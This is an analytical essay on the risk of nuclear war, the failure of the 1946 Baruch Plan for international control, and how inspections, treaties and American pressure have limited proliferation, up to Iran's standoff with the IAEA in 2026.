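Hellman then looks for annual risks that are clearly too high or too low. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the 66 years since 1955 without a nuclear war would have been about 1 in 1,000. At 0.1 per cent, present policies could continue for roughly 1,000 years before a nuclear war. With one crisis like the Cuban missile crisis every 66 years, there would be about 15 in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. He settles on 1 per cent, meaning anything from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent. For a child with 85 years to live, that range implies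 a 25 to 92 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war.

The lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and its participants disagreed. President John F. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. With one such crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's lower figure gives an annual risk of 0.5 per cent and Bundy's gives 0.015 per cent. On Bundy's figure, 15 crises would have only a 14 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear war, so Hellman's argument against 0.1 per cent fails.

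The discovery of the battlefield weapons makes Bundy's figure look too low. But Hellman reaches 1 per cent only if lesser crises also add a good deal of risk. One of his examples is a standoff with Russian troops at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, when a British general refused an order from his American superior for fear of starting a world war.

### Multiplying the steps

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates only the risk that the United States or Russia launches because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works back to the events and conditions that could cause it. The method adds the annual rates of events when any one of them would be enough, and multiplies probabilities when several conditions must hold together. To illustrate with invented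 numbers, if there were two serious alarms a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of reaching the president and a 1 per cent chance that the president would then launch, the risk of a launch would be 0.1 per cent a year.

Their actual inputs included American false-alarm counts from 1977 to 1983 and an annual chance of a severe crisis between 0 and 6 per cent, with 2 per cent the most likely value. Because these values were so uncertain, a computer drew them at random 10,000 times.

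| Assumption | Median annual risk | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe an alarm at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. The team knew of only one false alarm that had reached a leader for a decision, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. They estimated such probabilities with a formula that starts by treating every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After one case without a launch, it still gives an average of one in three, which seems far too high for a cautious leader in peacetime. The team warned that some inputs were probably overestimates and that the model left out many ways things could go wrong. They also had to assume that Russian warning systems worked much like American ones.

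The comparisons between safety measures are more useful than the total. If both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. Taking both sides' forces off alert half the time would lower it only to 0.5 per cent. Moving the submarines also lowered the risk more than taking forces off alert when the team assumed that leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis.

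### Asking people who forecast

The largest survey on the question comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. They surveyed experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

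| Group | People | Median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on nuclear policy | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

In the same survey, the median expert would raise the forecast by about 50 per cent if Iran got nuclear weapons by 2030, by 30 per cent if some other new state did, and by 100 per cent if a non-state group did. If each actor posed an equal and independent risk, a tenth would add only about 11 per cent. The experts evidently think that some new owners would be much more dangerous than the average of the present nine. But part of the increase may come from wider tensions, which would probably also be higher in a world where Iran builds a bomb.

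Fighting between existing nuclear powers would matter more. The median expert would triple the forecast after a war between Russia and the United States with at least 500 deaths, and slightly more than double it after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An accidental nuclear explosion would leave the median forecast unchanged. About 15 per cent of participants would lower theirs, reasoning that an accident might frighten governments into being more careful.

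The newest publication is an article based on the same survey, which Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) presented at a seminar in October 2025. It gives the same medians, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds that participants saw more benefit in a secure crisis hotline between all nuclear states than in a no-first-use policy or in ending the US president's sole launch authority.

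Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys. Converting all the estimates to annual rates makes them easier to compare, and the cumulative formula gives the total risk over 80 years if each rate stayed constant.

| Estimate | Event | Annual risk | Over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 2.2% | 83% |
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | 1% | 55% |
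| Barrett and colleagues, median | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% | 51% |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat | 0.68% | 42% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 18% |
| 12 experts on catastrophic risk, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity killed | 0.11% | 8% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 4% |

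Some of the spread is reasonable, because a single bomb should be more likely than a war that kills 800 million people. But Barrett's team gets almost the same risk for one route between two countries as Hellman gets for all routes together, so at least one of them is probably wrong. The superforecasters have the best record, but it comes mostly from questions settled within six months. Nobody has shown that anyone can forecast rare events twenty years ahead.

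### What the numbers can bear

Vague words can also be dangerous. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs thought the chance of success was 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good.

Hellman had long called for a serious official study of the risk, and his proposal led Congress to require one, according to a member of the study committee writing for Johns Hopkins APL. The resulting National Academies report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), set out the strengths and weaknesses of different methods. A second volume (National Academies, 2024) explains how to combine the steps of a scenario without assuming that they are independent. Analysts should multiply conditional probabilities: the chance of a crisis, the chance of a false alarm given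 a crisis, and the chance of a launch given both.

As an invented example, suppose that a severe crisis is under way on one day in 1,000, and that a convincing false alarm also happens on one day in 1,000. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in 2,700 years. If alarms are ten times as common during a crisis, because both sides are moving forces and watching closely, they coincide about once in 270 years.

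The National Academies also treat such a probability as an analyst's belief, which should change with new evidence such as a false alarm, rather than as a measured frequency like the failure rate of a tyre. Such an estimate can help a government decide whether to move its submarines or change its alert levels, as long as the decision would be the same across the plausible range of inputs, but it can't show whether the danger rose or fell by a tenth of a per cent last year.

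## Why did the 1946 plan for international control fail?

The risk of nuclear war would fall most if no government could use the weapons at all. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed an international authority that would own every dangerous nuclear plant in the world, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union made a rival proposal. Neither country accepted the other's, and by 1949 both had bombs.

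### Warnings that the monopoly would not last

In July 1944, before anyone had built a bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned in a memorandum that without an agreement on control, any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security" (quoted in his later *Open Letter to the United Nations*, reproduced by Atomic Archive). He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Franklin D. Roosevelt in August. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but had mostly made him wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

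In June 1945 seven Chicago scientists working on the bomb, led by James Franck, sent the War Department what became known as the Franck Report. They expected Soviet scientists to repeat the work within a few years however well the Americans kept their secrets, and saw no effective defence against the bomb. They thought the United States would be badly placed in an arms race because so much of its population and industry was in a few large cities. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, arguing that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that international control required.

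Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that either war or civilisation must end, and that an international authority would need the sole power to make the new bombs. In 1946 he argued that only an international government with a monopoly of serious armed force could permanently prevent great wars.

Governments accepted much of this. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there could be no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. A month later Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

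### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the committee's group of consultants. The other consultants were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. The group wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

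The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious idea, a treaty under which countries would run their own nuclear plants, promise not to make bombs and admit inspectors. Producing fuel for a power station and producing material for a bomb involve many of the same steps, so an inspector would have to work out what the owners of a lawful plant intended. One large uranium-enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as meters and accounts. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon know less than the people they were checking. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would take the job, because its motive was "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". A government that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

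The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Such a monopoly was conceivable because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits seemed to be rare. Countries could still produce medical isotopes and run research reactors and some power stations under licence.

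Any mine or plant that didn't belong to the Authority would then be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for. The consultants called this a "red light". Suppose instead that national plants were legal, and that inspectors checked 100 of them each year and wrongly accused two honest governments. A government that really was cheating could claim that it had been wrongly accused too. If national plants were banned, finding one would be enough to prove a violation.

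The consultants didn't expect the Authority's guards to hold off an army, so they wanted its plants and stockpiles spread among countries. If one government seized those on its territory, others could do the same and nobody would fall far behind. The plan would therefore give countries warning and time to respond, but it could not make bombs impossible. Spreading the plants also meant building dangerous ones in countries that had none, so if the treaty collapsed, more states than before would be able to make bombs.

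A technical weakness appeared almost at once. The licensed power stations were to use "denatured" fuel, uranium or plutonium mixed with other isotopes to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could undo this, but thought it would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one power station into a few weapons. Within weeks, public doubts led General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, to call its leading scientists together to assess the method, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the idea was misguided. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to run far more of the world's nuclear power itself.

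The consultants were also vague about the transition. The Authority would take control of raw materials first, then production plants, then work on explosives, but they set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. They left the order of these steps to the diplomats, arguing that it might determine whether countries accepted the plan, but not whether the plan would work once adopted.

### What Baruch changed

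President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. His speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, kept the Authority but made several changes.

Baruch's most conspicuous change to the consultants' plan was to add punishment. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, and said that no great power should be able to veto it. He estimated that a country might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, which left little time for debate. Zaidi and Dafoe write that his penalties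 could include atomic attack, but in the speech he left their severity to the treaty.

Abolishing the veto would have achieved little. The only serious punishment for a great power that broke the treaty was war, and the other countries could go to war regardless of the voting rules. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both made this point. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The Soviet Union, however, had reason to want a veto over the Authority's ordinary business, since the United States and its allies could outvote it almost everywhere in the United Nations.

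Baruch also made the order of steps less favourable to the Soviet Union. He wanted a survey of the world's uranium and thorium near the start, while the United States would stop making bombs only when the whole control system was working. The United States could therefore have learned what resources the Soviet Union had and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

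### Ban the bomb first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first agree to outlaw atomic weapons. They would destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* from that time (National Library of New Zealand).

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
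|---|---|---|---|
| First major step | Authority takes control of uranium and thorium | Survey and control of uranium and thorium | Ban on making and using the weapons |
| American bombs | No date for giving them up | Disposal once control works | Destruction within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them, with more room for private mining | Countries keep them |
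| Punishment | Left open | Agreed penalties, no veto | National laws and Security Council sanctions, with a veto |

Gromyko's sequence had the opposite flaw to Baruch's. The United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In July Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. Lilienthal's group also thought inspection was too weak, but concluded that countries needed something stronger.

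The Soviet position softened in the autumn, at least in public. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, traces this change through Stalin's cables. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose any verification. In November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved within two days. But these bodies would belong to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

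At the end of December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council. The plan still needed the Council's approval, and a Soviet veto was certain. Talks continued without result until after the first Soviet test in August 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, never received the powers that Lilienthal's group had wanted for their Authority.

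### Who was to blame?

The simplest explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Holloway thinks Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but mainly to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union.

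This evidence is strong but not conclusive. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so Stalin's refusal may have depended partly on what he expected the United States to do. Nobody tested him with an offer that required about equal concessions from both sides.

American officials had their own reasons not to make a deal. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Many also expected to keep the monopoly for years. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and, like Moscow, was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Hatz's 2025 review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a similar reading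 by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

Secrecy made the American lead look more valuable than it was. In January 1946 American war planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs, when they had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Officials who overestimated their arsenal and underestimated Soviet progress had little reason to hurry or make concessions. Secrecy had also delayed planning for international control, since few people could discuss it before August 1945.

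Mistrust grew throughout the negotiations. Washington and Moscow were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and early in 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring. Domestic politics also hurt the plan. Scientists who might have improved it spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American nuclear programme. Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch, who had told the public so often that the veto issue was vital that he could hardly compromise on it.

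Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that each of several of these causes might have been enough on its own. Secrecy and Baruch's appointment probably mattered least, because they affected how well the Americans negotiated. A better negotiator would still have faced Stalin's bomb programme and the American wish to keep a deterrent.

### Could any version have worked?

There is some reason to think a different plan could have won Soviet agreement. Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more pliable, but he changed his mind when it didn't. In December 1945 he adopted a modified version of a plan by Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science organiser, under which the United States would eventually convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Stalin's approval of inspection bodies in November 1946 shows that his public position could change. A plan that met Wallace's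 objection, for example by ending American bomb production at the same time as the Soviet uranium survey, would have been harder for Moscow to reject.

But a fairer timetable could not have removed the main obstacle. Inspectors who knew enough to reassure Washington that there was no secret Soviet programme would also have known where to bomb the Soviet plants. Ownership by an international authority would have required even more access than inspection. Negotiators can often get around mistrust by dividing a bargain into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once, but this works badly when a step can't be undone. Once the Soviet Union had revealed where its plants were and the United States had shared its technical knowledge, neither could have taken the information back.

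Zaidi and Dafoe think large changes might have made a difference, including a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior role, rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces, and leaders who worried far more about an arms race. They also cite a historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. On this evidence, better diplomacy might have produced a limited agreement, but probably not an international authority that owned the nuclear plants.

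The remaining possibility was force. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and Russell called for the United States to threaten war as part of his plan for world peace. One listener remembered him advocating a nuclear attack in a speech. The United States was poorly equipped for an attack, with only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and little idea where the Soviet plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe think an attack would probably have led to a general war, in which the Soviet army would have occupied much of Europe for at least a year and millions of people would have died.

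## What has kept the bomb out of most hands?

After the Baruch Plan failed, no treaty stopped a government from building a bomb. In March 1963, when four countries had tested a bomb, President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. Today there are nine. South Africa is the only other country known to have made nuclear weapons, and it took its six bombs apart.

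At an annual risk of 0.1 per cent per state, having 25 nuclear states instead of nine would raise the chance of a catastrophe over 80 years from 51 to 86 per cent.

Forecasts like Kennedy's mostly counted the countries that could build a bomb, and many of those turned out not to want one. By the usual counts, only about 30 of the world's 190 or so states have ever explored making nuclear weapons, and roughly two thirds of those stopped before they had any.

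### The scarce ingredient

Fissile material is by far the hardest part of a bomb to get. The United States spent more than four fifths of its wartime bomb budget on the plants that produced it, and a small share on designing the weapons.

Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238. The two forms are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by about 1 per cent, so separating them takes a large and precise plant. Enrichment means removing uranium-238 until the share of uranium-235 is high enough. The table starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and assumes no uranium-235 is lost.

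| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Uranium-238 atoms removed, out of 993 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Power stations | 825 |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 965 |
| 60% | Almost none outside Iran's stockpile | 988 |
| 90% | Weapons | 992 |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station. A country with a lawful fuel plant is therefore much closer to a bomb than the enrichment percentages suggest, the problem that worried Lilienthal's group in 1946.

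The alternative is plutonium, which reactors produce from uranium-238. Another plant then has to separate it from the intensely radioactive used fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as the rough amount from which someone might make a bomb.

### Keeping accounts

The IAEA doesn't own nuclear plants. It checks other people's accounts. Under a standard safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. For each plant and period, inspectors then work out

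material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

When inspectors compare the nuclear material a plant should have with what it does have, the difference should be zero. They can count solid items such as fuel rods. Liquids, powders and gases are harder to account for because they have to be measured, and every measurement has some error. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure the flow to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth by the IAEA's yardstick. Inspectors reduce the uncertainty by making the comparison more often, and they use cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

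Inspectors can't measure everything, so they sample. If a state has secretly emptied five of 100 containers, an inspector who checks 20 at random has a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one. Checking 45 raises the chance to 95 per cent. The IAEA also aims to detect a missing bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium within a month, because a government could quickly turn either into a weapon.

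All of this works only for material and plants that the inspectors know about. Iraq, for example, had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Saddam Hussein greatly expanded a secret enrichment programme, partly in uninspected buildings on the same site. The IAEA discovered the programme's size only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

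The Additional Protocol of 1997 expanded what states declare to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and where its inspectors can go. States that adopt it declare their uranium mines, their nuclear research, and the factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places outside their routine inspections at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if the place is on a site they are already visiting, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium. More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but joining is voluntary. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), until Iran resumes, the agency can't give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material.

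Another rule requires states to send the IAEA the design of a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. The earlier version let them wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped following the stricter rule in 2021 as well, and the IAEA describes it as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that doesn't follow it.

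Even the best inspections could miss a small centrifuge plant in an ordinary-looking building, or weapons research that uses no nuclear material. A state could also build up a stock of enriched uranium under inspection, then leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice.

Correct inspection findings help only if governments believe them. In early 2003, inspectors in Iraq reported no evidence that the country had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search teams found no revived programme either.

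### The bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament.

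Two other arrangements support the treaty. After India's first test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of nuclear equipment to countries without full safeguards. More than 30 countries also rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary, which gives them less reason to want their own.

It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, because the states that didn't want a bomb were also the most willing to sign. Costa Rica, which had abolished its army in 1948, gave up nothing by joining. Argentina and Brazil had both built enrichment plants outside full safeguards, but they began inspecting each other's nuclear facilities in 1991, years before either joined the NPT. They had returned to civilian rule and no longer saw each other as a serious threat, which probably mattered more than any treaty.

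American pressure has the clearest record of stopping states that wanted the bomb. South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country, but backed down when Washington threatened to end the alliance. Taiwan closed a reactor in 1988, also under American pressure, after one of its nuclear scientists passed information to the CIA. The pressure worked because both countries depended on the United States for their defence.

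Export controls seem mainly to have delayed countries seeking the bomb. The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that all seven countries that began a dedicated programme before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years. Hymans, however, attributes most of the slowdown to bad management, since many of the later programmes belonged to dictators who interfered with their scientists. If so, the fear that any determined government can build a bomb is exaggerated.

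The NPT probably contributes less directly. Each member knows that neighbours in the treaty have also promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and safeguards provide some evidence that they are keeping that promise. Without that evidence, Washington would often not have known which countries to pressure.

### States that got the bomb anyway

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and in each case a government that opposed the spread of nuclear weapons wanted something else more. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Israel, which had a French-built reactor, hid its plutonium plant from visiting American inspectors in the 1960s, and in 1969 President Nixon agreed in effect to stop pressing Israel as long as it neither tested nor announced a bomb. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment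 plant, then restored the aid after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan's help there.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Its first declaration, in 1992, listed only about 90 grams of plutonium. Inspectors found from samples taken at the plant that workers had separated plutonium more often than the government admitted, but enforcement then failed. North Korea refused to open two suspicious sites, froze its reactor under a 1994 deal with the United States, left the treaty in 2003 after the deal collapsed, and tested a bomb in 2006. An attack might have stopped it, but would have risked a war within artillery range of Seoul.

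Pakistan's programme led to a different kind of breach. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from his workplace in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He later ran Pakistan's enrichment plant and sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through companies and middlemen in several countries. Export controls were designed on the assumption that governments were the suppliers, and were poorly suited to a private network that ordered one innocent-looking part at a time. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

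Libya gave up its programme in December 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons.

Ukraine supplies a similar argument. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine sent the last of them to Russia in 1996, after Russia, Britain and the United States had promised in writing in Budapest to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. But Ukraine never had the codes to launch the missiles. It would have had to take control of the weapons against Russian and American opposition, then pay to maintain them during an economic collapse. The Budapest promise also did not commit anyone to fight for Ukraine, so the case is stronger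 evidence against relying on vague assurances than against relying on alliances such as NATO.

South Africa is the encouraging exception. It ended its programme around 1990, as Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and white minority rule was ending, and in 1993 it admitted that it had built bombs. Because the government wanted them to succeed, inspectors were then able to reconstruct years of production records to check that no uranium was missing.

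### Iran since June 2025

Iran is a party to the NPT and says it does not want a bomb. A 2015 agreement limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent, which no other non-nuclear state in the treaty has done. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites.

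Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. The IAEA estimated that just before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. The attacks ended this accounting, and nobody outside Iran has been able to check the stock since.

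In February 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of it was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Much of it had probably been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where satellite images showed vehicles coming and going. Iran also declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the day the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

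Attempts to restore inspections have repeatedly failed. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, agreed on new procedures with the agency in September, and cancelled them in November after the agency's board passed a resolution criticising Iran. By then, UN sanctions from before the 2015 deal were back in force. On 28 February 2026, two days after indirect talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. An interim agreement in June raised hopes of inspections, but Tehran insisted that they could start only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Fighting resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in an interview reported in Enikos' *Ιράν* (2026).

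On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The same step in 2006 led to a series of sanctions resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This time little is likely to follow, because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action in the Council.

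Inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power station in June and September 2026 but have seen none of the bombed sites. In November the IAEA said it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, and it suggested small steps towards normal inspections (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The head of Iran's nuclear organisation replied on 29 November that the agency couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

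Iran's war with the United States was still unresolved in late November. According to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026), Araghchi wanted to keep the uranium in Iran, though Iranian officials had earlier mentioned diluting it under IAEA supervision. Dilution would address much of the danger because Iran would have to enrich the uranium again, but inspectors would first have to determine how much Iran has.

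Iran might also leave the NPT. Members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal and a new defence doctrine (Fakti, *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). On 23 November the foreign ministry said that it had received no decision to withdraw and that Iran was still a party to the treaty (TASS, *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*).

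The attacks on Iran have probably delayed an Iranian bomb, but they have made it much harder to know by how much. Iran has lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium and hasn't tested a weapon in the nearly 18 months since. But inspectors could previously have noticed within weeks if the uranium had disappeared, and now they can't. Iran's leaders also have more reason to want a deterrent, as Saddam Hussein did after 1981. And there may be sites that bombs can't reach. Iran International reported an analysis by CSIS, an American research institute, of a complex under Pickaxe Mountain. Parts of the complex may lie 80 to 100 metres down, too deep for the heaviest American conventional bomb, so an attack might only block the entrances for a while.

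### A failed conference and nervous allies

NPT members review the treaty every five years. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the breakdown mainly to one paragraph, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on it. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded plants. Negotiators had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected.

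The conference president then proposed that countries at least agree on a better review procedure, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The next conference is due in 2031.

The president's description of the third failure as "disastrous for this regime" may be too strong, because the treaty's obligations don't depend on these documents and no state has left since the failures of 2015 and 2022. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) found that support for the treaty remained strong in words but weak in practice. A more serious test of the treaty is whether states that could build a bomb quickly still think they are safer without one.

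South Korea is the ally to watch. In July 2026, a record 61.1 per cent of South Koreans favoured a national bomb, up from 51.8 per cent a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Less than 40% of S. Koreans say unification with N. Korea necessary* (2026). A Gallup Korea poll in August put support at 65 per cent. The government has repeatedly said it has no plans to build a bomb because doing so would bring sanctions, according to Sputnik's *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026). It does plan nuclear-powered submarines that run on low-enriched uranium.

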